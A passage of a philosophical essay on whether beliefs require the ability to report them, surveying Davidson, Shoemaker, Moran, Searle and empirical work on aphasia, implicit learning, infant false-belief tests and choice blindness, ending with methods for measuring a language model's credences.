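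Gilbert Ryle and Eric Schwitzgebel focus more on what a believer is disposed to do than on what is inside the believer. Suppose an alien called Rudolfo arrives on Earth, becomes a tax lawyer and follows American football. We would naturally say he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we had no idea what was in his head. On the traditional version of this view, believing something means being disposed to agree when somebody says it, to show surprise if it turns out to be false, and to rely on it when making plans.

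Philosophers often mention the disposition to agree, but some believers would not show it. A citizen of Moscow in 1937 who thought that Stalin's purges were wrong, for example, would have risked arrest by saying so. Schwitzgebel therefore counts private dispositions too, such as a tendency to feel disapproval. He also thinks that people who have only some of the relevant dispositions may be in between believing and not believing. We might say this of the woman who tells visitors where her kitchen bin is and then walks to the old corner. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's attempt to revive dispositionalism fails. Whoever is right, neither a dispositionalist nor a representationalist has to give the woman's words more weight than her behavior.

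On Daniel Dennett's theory, a system can have beliefs without being able to talk. He thinks that having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in complex patterns that we can predict by attributing beliefs. For example, we could not have predicted from the physics of someone's body that she would board up her windows, make phone calls and stock up on food, but her behavior makes sense if she believes that a hurricane may be coming. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine also has beliefs, such as the belief that you won't sacrifice a rook for a pawn.

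Many philosophers in all these camps are also functionalists, who define a belief by its typical causes and effects. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that it is red, and beliefs combine with desires to cause intentions. Functionalists often add that someone who believes something will typically assert it when conditions favour sincerity. They mean a first-order assertion, such as "The shirt is red", rather than a self-report, such as "I believe the shirt is red". Brian Loar's account, which is more detailed than most, puts more weight on perception and action than on assertion.

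### Surprise and the concept of belief

Donald Davidson shared Dennett's interest in how we interpret behaviour, but he thought that only creatures with a language have beliefs. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs his main argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
2. A creature that has the concept of belief has a language.
3. So a creature that has beliefs has a language.

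The first premise seems to demand too much, since believing that it is raining looks easier than thinking about belief. Davidson defends it in *Rational Animals* with an example about surprise. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. A creature without beliefs might be startled, but Davidson thinks that to be surprised he must notice the contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now, and so have a belief about a belief. He claims that having any single belief requires a general stock of beliefs, and that anyone with such a stock must be able to be surprised in this way.

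Davidson supports the second premise by pointing out that beliefs can be true or false, so someone who has the concept of belief understands that the world may differ from what she thinks. He suggests that we get this idea by talking to each other, and offers an analogy. If he were bolted to the ground, he could tell in which direction an object lay but not how far away it was. Because he can move, he can work out the distance by taking bearings from two places. Similarly, two creatures who respond to the same object and can talk about it can each understand that it exists independently of what they think. Davidson needs to show that there is no other way to acquire the idea, but he writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this."

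Roskies objects that no single meaning of "the concept of belief" makes both premises true. It might mean understanding that another person has a false belief. Most developmental psychologists think children acquire this ability at about four. If they are right, the first premise is false, because a child of two or three who says "I think the ball is under the bed" surely has beliefs already. If infants have the ability, as other psychologists report, the second premise is false. Davidson may mean only the understanding that things are not always as one takes them to be. Roskies argues that if surprise is the test for this, infants pass it before they can speak, so the second premise is again false.

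Davidson could reply that the infants are merely startled. This would save the second premise but make the first much harder to accept. A creature might expect a coin, look for it, find nothing and stop expecting it, without thinking about its own expectation. Davidson is right that a believer must be able to change her mind. The coin example shows that adults often notice when they have changed their minds, but he needs the stronger claim that nobody could have beliefs without being able to notice such changes.

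Roskies also finds two problems with the analogy with taking bearings. Two creatures could respond to an object and to each other by acting together, without speaking. And I could not use another person to discover a world outside my mind unless I already took her to be part of it.

Another of Davidson's arguments uses an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat up a maple tree. We can't say whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the tree or that it went up the maple, and Davidson suggests that a state with no definite content is not a thought. Roskies answers that even if beliefs and sentences both have definite contents, it doesn't follow that only creatures with sentences have beliefs. If Fodor is right, a dog might have a language of thought without speaking any language.

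Even if Davidson's main argument succeeded, it would show who can have beliefs but not which of those beliefs they can report, so Samet's reply to such views would still apply. In a later essay, "The Second Person", Davidson says that English speakers know the conditions under which indefinitely many sentences are true, and that they don't need to put this knowledge into words. Some of his remarks suggest a more modest view, that we could never confirm what dogs and infants think because they can't speak. That would limit our attributions of belief but leave open whether the beliefs exist.

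### Could a rational person be blind to her own beliefs?

Sydney Shoemaker's argument concerns knowledge of one's own beliefs more directly. He imagines someone who is "self-blind". She is rational and has the concept of belief, but can find out what she believes only as other people could, for example by watching what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge gives several reasons why Shoemaker thought that no such person is possible. The best known goes roughly like this:

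1. A self-blind person could believe that it is snowing and yet have good evidence from her own behaviour that she did not believe it.
2. She might then judge, "It's snowing, but I don't believe that it is."
3. A rational person who has the concept of belief would not make this judgement.
4. So a rational person who has the concept of belief cannot be self-blind.

The judgement in the second premise is an example of Moore's paradox. Both halves could be true, since snow can fall without anyone believing it, but it would be absurd to assert them together. Shoemaker adds that a self-blind person could not tell others what she believed, and so could not cooperate with them. If she were also blind to her sensations, she might see herself taking an aspirin without realising that she was in pain.

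Shoemaker directed the argument against the view that we perceive our mental states through an inner sense, since a rational person might presumably lack such a sense. Amy Kind replied that even if every rational person can know her own beliefs, she could still know them through an inner sense. Hilary Kornblith and Quassim Cassam worry more generally that a standard of rationality high enough to rule out self-blindness may be too high for human beings to meet.

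A self-blind person could also avoid Moore's paradox by adopting a policy of being as ready to say "I believe it's snowing" as she was to say "It's snowing", whatever her behaviour suggested. Shoemaker thought that a rational person in her position would learn to talk like this, and that nothing she did would then distinguish her from someone who knew her own beliefs. He inferred that she would know them. But we could also infer that talking like someone with self-knowledge requires less than we thought. The policy would work as long as the same belief lay behind both statements, and she would not need any special way of detecting that belief.

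Shoemaker's own explanation was that, in a rational creature with the right concepts, believing something partly consists in believing that one believes it. This would closely connect belief and self-knowledge, but only for some believers. It does not cover Stich's toddler, who cannot yet answer questions about what he believes. The patient with the girdle has the concept of belief but does not know that he has the belief his therapist attributes to him. Shoemaker could say that the patient is not fully rational, but people who are not fully rational still have beliefs, so the explanation would not show that he lacks this one.

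### Answering by looking at the world

Gareth Evans observed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you answer by thinking about international politics, not by examining your mind. You would do the same if they asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this transparency, because you seem to look through your belief at the world.

It is puzzling that thinking about armies and treaties should tell you anything about yourself. Richard Moran tried to explain it by distinguishing two ways of asking what one believes. A patient may ask what his behaviour reveals about him, as his therapist would. Or he may ask what to think, and settle the matter by considering reasons. Moran argues, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents him, that:

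1. We could not think rationally unless we were entitled to assume that our reasons shape our beliefs.
2. We do think rationally, so we are entitled to assume it.
3. If I may assume that my reasons shape my beliefs, I may answer "Do I believe this?" by considering the reasons for thinking it true.
4. So I can know what I believe without observing myself.

Lucy O'Brien objects that this makes self-knowledge too sophisticated. To be justified in saying that she believes a war is coming, a person would have to recognise that her reasons for expecting one are also evidence about her own mind. Most people know what they believe without ever having thought about this.

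Alex Byrne has a simpler version, in which we infer "I believe that it's snowing" directly from "It's snowing". Nobody can reason from a premise she does not believe, so whoever makes this inference reaches a true conclusion, even if it is not snowing. The inference is still odd. If I merely suppose that it is snowing, I can conclude that the roads would be slippery, but not that I would believe it was snowing. Matthew Boyle objects that the inference could not seem reasonable to the person making it, since the truth of a claim does not generally imply that she believes it.

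Another objection matters more for hidden beliefs. Nishi Shah and David Velleman point out that considering a question may give you a new belief instead of revealing one you already had. Stich thought this would have happened to the men in Hess's experiment if they had been asked about the pupils.

The method can also miss a belief. If the patient with the girdle considers whether people think less of him for being fat, he will say no, and so will deny having the belief that his therapist attributes to him. Moran can still say that the patient has it. He distinguishes attributing a belief to oneself on evidence from avowing it, and thinks that therapy may take a patient from the first to the second. This resembles Nagel's distinction between accepting a diagnosis and recognising it from the inside. For Moran, a person who can only attribute a belief to himself on evidence has lost an important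 kind of authority over it, which implies that he still has the belief.

Akeel Bilgrami starts from a similar idea about rational agency but draws a stronger conclusion, that anyone who has a belief also believes that she has it. He thinks that beliefs are commitments, and that someone with a commitment must be prepared to criticise herself if she fails to live up to it. For example, someone who believes that debts grow quickly should be ready to criticise herself for ignoring her own debts. She could not do this unless she thought that she had the belief.

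This would make self-knowledge necessary for every belief, but it may lead to a regress. If a belief requires a second belief that one has the first, the second seems to require a third, and so on. Bilgrami could stop the regress by denying that the second belief is a commitment, but then people could have some beliefs without knowing it. Boyle can avoid the regress because he thinks consciously believing something already includes an awareness of believing it, which is not a separate belief. However, his claim covers only conscious beliefs, so it doesn't rule out unconscious ones.

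### Must a belief be able to become conscious?

Other philosophers tie belief to consciousness, without requiring believers to think about their beliefs. John Searle called his version the connection principle. It holds that an unconscious mental state such as a belief must be the sort of thing that could become conscious. Searle used it to argue that the unconscious rules Chomsky attributes to speakers are not mental states at all. His argument starts from the point that Ralph and Ortcutt illustrated, that a person can believe something under one description but not under another:

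1. Every belief represents its object in one way and not another.
2. Facts about neurons and behaviour alone cannot determine which way this is.
3. While a belief is unconscious, it consists only of facts about neurons.
4. So an unconscious state can represent its object in a particular way only because it could cause a conscious thought that does so.

On this view, a sleeping woman's neurons amount to a belief that Paris is in France because of the conscious effects they could have when she is awake. But if possible effects can make a state a belief, we need a reason to count only the conscious ones. Ralph may chat happily to the man with the umbrella while searching everywhere for the head of the Scottish Secret Service, unaware that both are Ortcutt. His behaviour seems to show how he thinks of Ortcutt, whether or not the thought ever becomes conscious.

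Searle would answer, in line with his second premise, that someone could always find another interpretation of the same behaviour. Davidson and Dennett agree that incompatible interpretations may sometimes fit a person equally well. They conclude that there may then be no fact about which interpretation is correct, without doubting that the person has beliefs. Unless Searle can show that this conclusion is unacceptable, he has not shown that consciousness is needed to determine what a belief is about.

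Smithies reaches a similar position from Moore's paradox. Suppose a woman believes it is snowing but has misleading evidence that she does not believe it. If she had no other way to know her belief, it might seem reasonable for her to accept both that it is snowing and that she doesn't believe it. Smithies thinks this combination is always irrational, and infers that a fully rational person would be in a position to know all her beliefs. He explains how this is possible using his definition of belief as a disposition to make conscious judgements. More recently, he has described it as a disposition to feel conviction.

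Smithies's argument depends mostly on his definition of belief. Without it, he could conclude only that someone with an inaccessible belief is not fully rational, not that the belief does not exist. People often hold beliefs that are irrational to hold together, and we do not usually conclude that one of them is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Smithies's conception of belief is nonstandard, and that he and other rationalists still have to show that their accounts apply to states people actually have. The dispute is over whether hidden states that guide reasoning and action, like the one behind the speaker's hunches about a rule of grammar, count as beliefs.

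If Smithies or Searle is right, speakers do not believe the tag rule. But neither theory requires speech, because a paralysed person can still make conscious judgements. The theories also do not require self-reports, since Stich's toddler can judge that the dog is outside without being able to say whether he believes it.

### Saying "I believe" without looking inside

A language model could be ready to say "I believe that Paris is in France" whenever it is ready to say "Paris is in France", and have no other way to find out about its own states. It would use the word "believe" fluently and never fall into Moore's paradox by saying "Paris is in France, but I don't believe it". If its statement about Paris expresses a belief, its statement about itself is true. But someone who doubts that the first statement expresses a belief will learn nothing from the second. This method would also not work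 for other kinds of self-report. For example, by thinking about 36 and 59, the model could work out their sum, but not how it had added them.

A representationalist would ask whether the model represents the fact about Paris and uses that representation for more than this one sentence. Schwitzgebel would ask what else the model is disposed to do. His account also includes dispositions to have certain feelings, which might be hard to apply here because it is unclear whether a language model feels anything. Dennett would ask whether attributing the belief to the model would help us predict its behaviour better. None of these questions depends on whether the model has special access to its own states.

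Davidson would not have ruled out the model as a believer because of what it is made of. In *Turing's Test*, he says that if his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would change his mind about what people can be made of and still think his friend was a person. He thought linguistic communication was enough to show that a creature has the concept of belief, but fluency alone did not count as communication for him, because communication requires two creatures to respond to the same objects in a shared world. It is hard to tell whether a system trained mainly on text does this, and better access to its own activations would not answer the question.

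Shoemaker would have to say that a model without self-knowledge either was not fully rational or lacked the concept of belief, despite using the word correctly. In either case, it could still have beliefs. He might also say that a model that always spoke and acted as if it knew its beliefs did know them. We could not then treat its fluent reports as evidence that it had a separate way of detecting its states, because he would credit it with self-knowledge even if it had no such ability.

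Expressivists, who compare avowals with winces and smiles, have a different reason not to worry about introspective access. Dorit Bar-On thinks that when someone says "I'm so happy!", the words come directly from her happiness, without her first judging that she is happy. If a model's "I believe that Paris is in France" came directly from a belief in the same way, it could be a genuine avowal even if the model had not examined itself. We would still have to establish that the model had the belief. And the model could have the belief without avowing it, just as a person can be happy without saying so.

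On Searle's and Smithies's views, a model can have beliefs only if it is capable of conscious thought. Without that capacity, even perfectly accurate descriptions of its own activations would not give it beliefs. A model capable of conscious thought might also have beliefs that it never reports.

Self-knowledge would matter most on Bilgrami's view, since a model that did not believe it had any commitments would not have any. It might apologise whenever a user pointed out a contradiction, but it could have learned to do that from examples of people apologising, so the apology would be weak evidence that it was criticising itself. If we denied that such a model has beliefs on these grounds, we would have to say the same of a two-year-old who looks under the bed for her ball but is too young to think about her own beliefs. That seems a good reason to reject self-knowledge as a requirement for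 belief.

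## When does failure to report count against a belief?

A belief can exist without a report, but the absence of a report can still be good evidence that there is no belief. When a quiz contestant fails to name the discoverer of the Pacific, the audience concludes that he doesn't know, because he would probably have given the name if he did. They wouldn't conclude this if he had fainted, because he would have said nothing whether or not he knew. On the evidential view, failure to report a belief counts against it only to the extent that someone who held it would be likely to report it.

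We can express this as a ratio of two probabilities:

P(no report | belief) / P(no report | no belief)

The upright line means "given". The first probability is the chance that a person would fail to report the belief if she had it, and the second is the chance that she would fail to report it if she didn't. If the two are equal, the ratio is 1 and her failure to report the belief is not evidence either way. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more that failure counts against the belief. To find the odds that she has the belief after she fails to report it, we multiply the odds we gave beforehand by this ratio.

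Suppose, using figures only for illustration, that we think there is a 50% chance that the contestant knows the answer. People who know an answer nearly always give it when there is a prize, so if he knows it, let the chance that he fails to give it be 0.05. If he doesn't know it, he might still make a lucky guess, so let the chance that he fails be 0.99. The ratio of these chances is 0.05/0.99, so if he fails, the probability that he knows the answer falls from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.99), or about 5%.

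Suppose we give a 50% probability to a speaker's believing a certain rule of grammar. If Chomsky is right about such rules, she will probably be unable to state or recognise it even if she believes it, so let the chance of failure be 0.90 if she believes it and, again, 0.99 if she doesn't. Her failure then lowers the probability that she believes it from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. It gives us no reason to think that she does believe the rule, and someone who began with a probability of 10% would still give it about 9%.

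People who disagree about tacit knowledge will disagree about the figure of 0.90. Cooper in effect puts it at 0 for a healthy speaker who has read and understood the rule, because he makes acknowledgement a condition of knowing the rule. Someone who thinks that an integrated belief can normally help us answer questions will also find 0.90 too high. If we lower it to 0.40, the speaker's silence leaves a probability of about 29%. But on this view her silence matters only as evidence that the rule is isolated, so if we already have direct evidence of that, we should not count the silence again in full.

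Repeating a question rarely helps, because whatever prevented the first answer will probably prevent the second. Finding out what that was and asking in another way is more useful.

### When the words are gone

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, and global aphasia affects both speech and comprehension. *Global aphasia and the language of thought* (Adams, 2020) describes SA, a retired police officer whom the psychologists Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal studied in 2000. SA had severe damage to the language areas of his left temporal lobe. He showed no sign of being able to form a sentence in speech or writing, and when he had to match "The man chased the dog" to one of two pictures, he was as likely to choose the one in which the dog chased the man.

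Varley and Siegal tested whether SA could still work out what other people believe. They showed him containers, such as a pillbox with buttons in it, and asked either what somebody else would think was inside or what was really inside. To teach him the difference between the two questions, they first had him guess how many balls were in a bag while he looked at a card with a thought bubble and the word "think", and then count the balls in front of a card with the word "really". His answers about the containers were not perfect, but they were well above chance. In another test, he pointed to the likely cause of an event in a picture. For a car that had hit a tree, the right answer was an alcoholic drink, and the wrong ones were a helicopter and an axe. He scored at the 84th percentile at arranging pictures to tell a story.

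Other patients have shown similar abilities. MR, who also had severe problems with grammar, answered all five of his false-belief questions correctly. *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning* describes a third patient, PH, who did almost perfectly on such tests and passed a nonverbal test about what one person thinks another person believes. PR, who understood few words, could work out 50 − ((4 + 7) × 4). He could tell 7 − 2 from 2 − 7, although he could not tell from a sentence whether a man was chasing a dog or the dog was chasing the man.

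SA's pointing was a report of a kind, but it was about the pillbox and not about his own mind. Because he can't form sentences, he will fail to say that there are buttons in the box whether or not he believes it. The probability of silence is close to 1 in both cases, so his silence is almost no evidence about what he believes.

Some researchers doubt that these patients had lost as much language as it seems. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* notes that patients whose main problem is grammar can often still match single words to pictures, and may still talk to themselves silently. In that study, such patients reasoned relatively well, unlike those who could not produce meaningful language at all. *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* reports on 14 people with a disease that gradually destroys grammar.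 They were worse than healthy people at judging whether silent films about false beliefs had the right ending, and their ability to repeat sentences best predicted how well they did.

These results give us reason to doubt that all reasoning survives the loss of language. They give us much less reason to doubt what SA believed about the pillbox, since his answers are evidence of that. A progressive disease may also damage both grammar and reasoning without one depending on the other.

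A similar dispute concerns autistic children who speak little or not at all. *Exploring the clinical features of minimally verbal autistic children*, a commentary, notes that some of them have nonverbal IQ scores near the average, and that speech requires planning and timing movements, an ability that may be impaired in a child who understands a good deal. *Brain function in language and associated networks* argues instead that cognition is not preserved in nonverbal autism and that these children's comprehension never reaches normal levels. Both sides appeal to what the children can do on tests that require no speech, so neither needs to treat their silence as a measure of what they think.

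### What learners cannot say

Silence is harder to interpret in people who speak normally. In 1967, the psychologist Arthur Reber asked volunteers to memorise strings of letters such as TPTXVS. Only afterwards did he tell them that a set of rules determined which letters could follow which. Without saying what the rules were, he asked them to pick out the new strings that obeyed them. In experiments of this kind, people typically sort between 60% and 80% of the strings correctly, when guessing would give 50%, yet most can say little about the rules. Reber concluded that his volunteers had learned the structure of the strings unconsciously.

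David Shanks and Mark St. John argued in 1994 that such experiments rarely justify this conclusion. They proposed two criteria that a test of awareness must meet before failing it counts as evidence that a person is unaware. The information criterion requires the test to measure awareness of the information that produces the person's performance. The sensitivity criterion requires the test to be able to detect all of the person's relevant conscious knowledge.

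Reber's volunteers might have known something simpler than his rules. A volunteer might have noticed that T often came before X and that X never came before T, and sorted the new strings by looking for familiar pairs. She would then have been unable to state the rules because she had never learned them. In 1990, Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found that people who had studied only pairs of letters later sorted whole strings nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings.

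Asking people to describe the rules may also miss some of what they know, because they tend to leave out hunches they are unsure of, even though any hunch can help them sort. Don Dulany and two colleagues (1984) therefore asked people to mark the letters that made each string acceptable or unacceptable. The marks accounted for most of their success in sorting, so people were apparently aware of much of what they had learned.

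Failure to report a belief is stronger evidence against it when the test is better at detecting the belief. Suppose we start out 50% confident that a learner consciously knows which pairs of letters are allowed. If we ask her for the rules, she might have an 80% chance of saying nothing useful if she knows the pairs, and a 99% chance if she doesn't. Her failure would then lower our confidence to about 45%. If we instead ask her to mark the important letters, she might have a 20% chance of failing if she knows the pairs, and a 90% chance if she is guessing. Failure on this test would lower our confidence to about 18%.

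Some researchers doubt that better tests will always uncover conscious knowledge. Barbara Knowlton, Seth Ramus and Larry Squire reported in 1992 that patients with amnesia could sort new strings about as well as healthy people, though they were much worse at recognising the strings they had studied. Zoltan Dienes and colleagues (1995) found that people did better than chance even on strings for which they said they were guessing. Annette Kinder and Shanks replied to the first finding with a computer model that had only one memory system and produced the same pattern when it learned more slowly. The second finding is harder to explain away, though people may say they are guessing when they have a faint idea they don't trust. People probably learn some things in these experiments without realising it, but probably fewer than Reber thought.

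The information criterion matters for grammar too. When a speaker doesn't recognise a linguist's statement of the rule for "won't he?", she may be using an equivalent rule, or a collection of narrower ones. Her failure to recognise the statement would then be poor evidence that no rule guides her. But this wouldn't help the linguist, because a speaker who uses some other rule does not believe the one he proposed.

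### Infants and apes

Young infants and apes cannot make reports, so we must rely on other evidence of their beliefs. Many studies of them test whether they can represent the false beliefs of others. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes an experiment by Onishi and Baillargeon in which 15-month-olds watched an actor leave a toy in one place. The toy moved to a new place while she was away. When she came back, the infants looked longer if she searched in the new place than if she searched where she had left it. Onishi and Baillargeon took this to show that the infants were surprised, and so had expected her to act on her false belief.

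In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that most of 20 two-year-olds looked in advance towards the place where a person falsely believed a ball to be. Christopher Krupenye and colleagues (2016) found something similar in apes. In one of their films, a person saw an object go into one of two boxes. While the person was out of sight, somebody in an ape costume moved the object and then took it away entirely. Of the 22 apes that looked at either box when the person returned, 17 looked first at the one where he would expect to find the object. The apes had seen the object taken away, so a belief that it was still in the box could not explain where they looked.

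These findings have not held up well in children. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* reports that Kampis and colleagues did not get the original result, even though some of the original researchers took part. In *Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, only 7 of 22 infants looked first to the place that fitted the actor's false belief, which was no better than chance. According to Zimmer, a review of 65 published and unpublished attempts to repeat such experiments found that failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes.

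*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports the largest test so far, ManyBabies 2, which included 521 toddlers in 37 laboratories and 703 adults in 34. The researchers asked whether toddlers distinguish someone who knows where a thing is from someone who doesn't, a simpler question than in earlier studies. They showed participants cartoons in which one character chases another, who escapes through a tunnel with two exits and hides in a box near one of them. The chaser then enters the tunnel, and viewers have a few seconds to look at the exit where they expect him to appear. In the test films, the other character hides in one box and then moves to the second, while the chaser either watches this or comes back only when it is over.

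As the researchers had predicted, adults looked more at the correct exit when the chaser knew where to go. Toddlers looked at it more than chance when he knew, but even more when he didn't. Zimmer suggests that toddlers may not yet distinguish knowledge from ignorance, or that they may have understood the films differently. For instance, the chaser was away for longer when he was ignorant. Before collecting the data, the researchers had warned that a negative result would not show that toddlers lacked the ability.

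The same ratio explains why this warning was right. In an early trial of the films, before the test of knowledge and ignorance, 68% of toddlers' first looks went to the correct exit. Suppose that every toddler in that trial expected the chaser to come out there. Then a toddler with the right expectation still looks the wrong way 32% of the time, and a toddler with no expectation does so half the time. If we began by thinking it 50% likely that a toddler had the expectation, one wrong look would lower that only to about 39%. (If only some of the toddlers had the expectation, those who did must have looked correctly more often, and a wrong look would count for more.) Averaging over hundreds of children reduces this noise, but it does not show what the looks mean. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) points out that an infant may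 look longer because she is surprised, interested or confused, and that most tasks cannot distinguish these.

A child's actions may also disagree with her words. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* describes an experiment where children could show which box they expected a character to come to by answering a question, looking, or moving a mat there. Their looks and their use of the mat fitted the character's false belief more often than the opposite pattern, but their spoken answers did not. We would have missed this if we had only asked them. Even so, half the children moved the mat to the box containing the object whatever the character believed, and the rest may have followed a simple rule about what he had seen.

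All these experiments concern beliefs about other people's minds. An infant who knows nothing about false beliefs may still believe that a toy is in the box, and there is better evidence for beliefs of this kind. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months*, 18-month-olds looked more at an object's actual location, regardless of where an onlooker thought it was, so they apparently remembered where it had gone.

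Apes also use such information in more than one way. In experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for hidden food, and took more of it when its rival had not seen where it was. The chimpanzee may have understood what its rival knew, or it may only have learned to avoid food that a dominant animal had been watching. Either way, it knew where the food was and used that information differently depending on the situation. This is some evidence of the flexibility that the rat with the poisoned soup lacked. Davidson would still deny that the chimpanzee had beliefs, but he would do so because it has no language, rather than because it failed to answer when it could have.

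The table compares the failures discussed so far, starting from even odds in each case. Only the figure of 0.32 rests on an experiment.

| Failure | Chance of it with the belief | Chance of it without | Probability that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contestant gives no answer | 0.05 | 0.99 | 5% |
| A learner cannot mark the important letters | 0.20 | 0.90 | 18% |
| A toddler looks first at the wrong exit | 0.32 | 0.50 | 39% |
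| A learner cannot describe the rules | 0.80 | 0.99 | 45% |
| A speaker does not recognise a rule of grammar | 0.90 | 0.99 | 48% |
| A patient who cannot form sentences says nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

Only the first two failures are good reasons not to attribute a belief. In both cases, the person understands the question, has a way to answer it, and would probably use the belief in answering if she had it.

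### Reports that get the cause wrong

People also make confident reports about themselves that are false. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described several experiments in which people were wrong about why they had done something. In one, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which was the best. The pairs were identical, but about 40% of people chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. People explained their choice by citing the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

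Nisbett and Wilson concluded that any introspective access we may have to the causes of our choices is not enough to make our reports reliable. They also noticed that people who had not taken part in an experiment often gave the same explanations as those who had. This suggests that participants were relying on common-sense theories about why people do things rather than on privileged access, a way of learning about their own minds that observers lack.

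Ben Newell and Shanks argued in 2014 that the experimenters may have asked for the wrong information when they asked about position. Perhaps the shoppers went from left to right and kept whichever pair seemed at least as good as the best so far. That rule would favour the last pair, but the shoppers would have been thinking about quality the whole time. If so, "I chose them for the quality" was more incomplete than false. Wilson himself narrowed the original claim in 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that people do have privileged access to the causes of their responses when those causes are conscious, and that he and Nisbett had been wrong about such cases.

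Even if we accept the original conclusion, it concerns only why the shoppers chose as they did. Like a speaker who gives the wrong reason for saying "won't he?", a shopper could be mistaken about the cause of her choice without being wrong about her own opinion. If she said she thought her pair was the best, we would usually be right to believe that she thought so, even though all four pairs were the same.

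### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain why. In three of the 15 trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any.

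Someone who noticed a swap might have been too polite to mention it, so the researchers also asked about it afterwards. Including everyone who then claimed to have been suspicious raised the figure to 26%. The explanations people gave after a swap were about as detailed, emotional and certain as those they gave after an ordinary choice, with hardly any differences. If people explain a choice they never made just as well as one they did make, a fluent explanation is very weak evidence of what caused the choice.

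The participants were wrong about more than causes, because they also accepted a preference they had not expressed. But they may have been right about their preference at the time they spoke. In a later study, Johansson and colleagues found that people who had accepted a swapped photograph were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. So a participant who says "I like this one" may be describing a preference the trick has just given her, and her mistake is about what she preferred a minute earlier.

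Few people care much which of two strangers' faces is more attractive, so the effect might be limited to weak preferences. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) therefore tried a similar trick with moral opinions. After people had rated the statements in a questionnaire, they secretly reversed two of the statements and asked people to explain their answers. At least one reversal was accepted by 69% of the participants. But people can agree with a general moral principle without having thought about it much, and it would be surprising if most of them could be led this way to deny that Paris is in France.

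Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces and added an interview that helped people recall, step by step, how they had made their choice. After the interview, people detected the swap in 80% of cases. The earlier failures to detect it therefore did not show that people couldn't access the information. They had not needed it, and nobody had asked for it in a way that would help them recall it.

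These results bear on recognition, because Nagel's patient accepts a belief when his analyst suggests it, and the participants accepted a preference when the experimenter presented it as theirs. Suppose a person always accepts her real choice and accepts a swapped one 74% of the time, since people detected 26% of the swaps. If the probability that the choice was hers starts at 50%, her acceptance raises it to 1/(1 + 0.74), or only about 57%. If she has first gone through Petitmengin's interview and accepts a swap just 20% of the time, her acceptance raises it to about 83%. The swapped photograph was unusually misleading evidence, and an analyst's suggestion may be easier to resist. Still, when someone accepts a belief that another person has proposed, we should want to know how often she would have accepted one she didn't hold.

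## What can show that a language model believes something, apart from its self-reports?

Researchers find out what a chimpanzee believes about hidden food by watching where it goes. A language model mostly produces text, so there is less to watch, but not all of that text is self-report. Its first-order assertions, such as "Paris is in France", can be evidence of what it believes, and so can its work on tasks where a belief would make a difference. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, or give it a new belief and see what else changes.

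### Is it the case that Paris is in France?

Philosophers sometimes measure how strongly a person believes something by the bets she would accept. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model cannot collect its winnings and might not care about them anyway. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues propose a substitute. We ask the model, "Is it the case that Paris is in France?" and look at the probabilities it gives to different replies. We add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes" and "indeed", and do the same for the ways of disagreeing. The model's credence, or strength of belief, is then:

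cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here p is the claim, as(p) is the probability that the model assents to it, and ds(p) is the probability that it dissents. If the model assents with probability 0.72, dissents with probability 0.08 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence in p is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9.

A model that answers "yes" when asked whether Paris is in France is making a statement about Paris, not a self-report. Hofweber and colleagues exclude replies like "I am quite sure that Paris is in France", because these also describe the model's own state. They can then ask separately whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credences. They admit that the method would not work for a model that lies.

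We can then check whether the model's credences fit together. For example, its credences in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" should add up to 1. Suppose it has a credence of 0.6 in each. The Brier score measures how far credences are from the truth by adding up their squared errors, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Whichever claim is true, the model scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)², or 0.52. Credences of 0.5 would score 0.50, so they would be closer to the truth either way. James Joyce proved in 1998 that whenever credences break the rules of probability, some other credences obey the rules and are closer to the truth no matter which claims are true.

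Only something that aims at the truth has this reason to be coherent, and Hofweber and colleagues doubt that every language model does. A man who falsely believes that he is the head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but he could imagine the same thing without making one, because truth is the standard for beliefs. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model only learns to predict text, so its internal states need only help with that, even when the text is false. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only this training does not generally have beliefs, even if it represents the world. They think it might acquire them if people reward it for truthful answers, connect it to a camera, or choose its training text for its truth.

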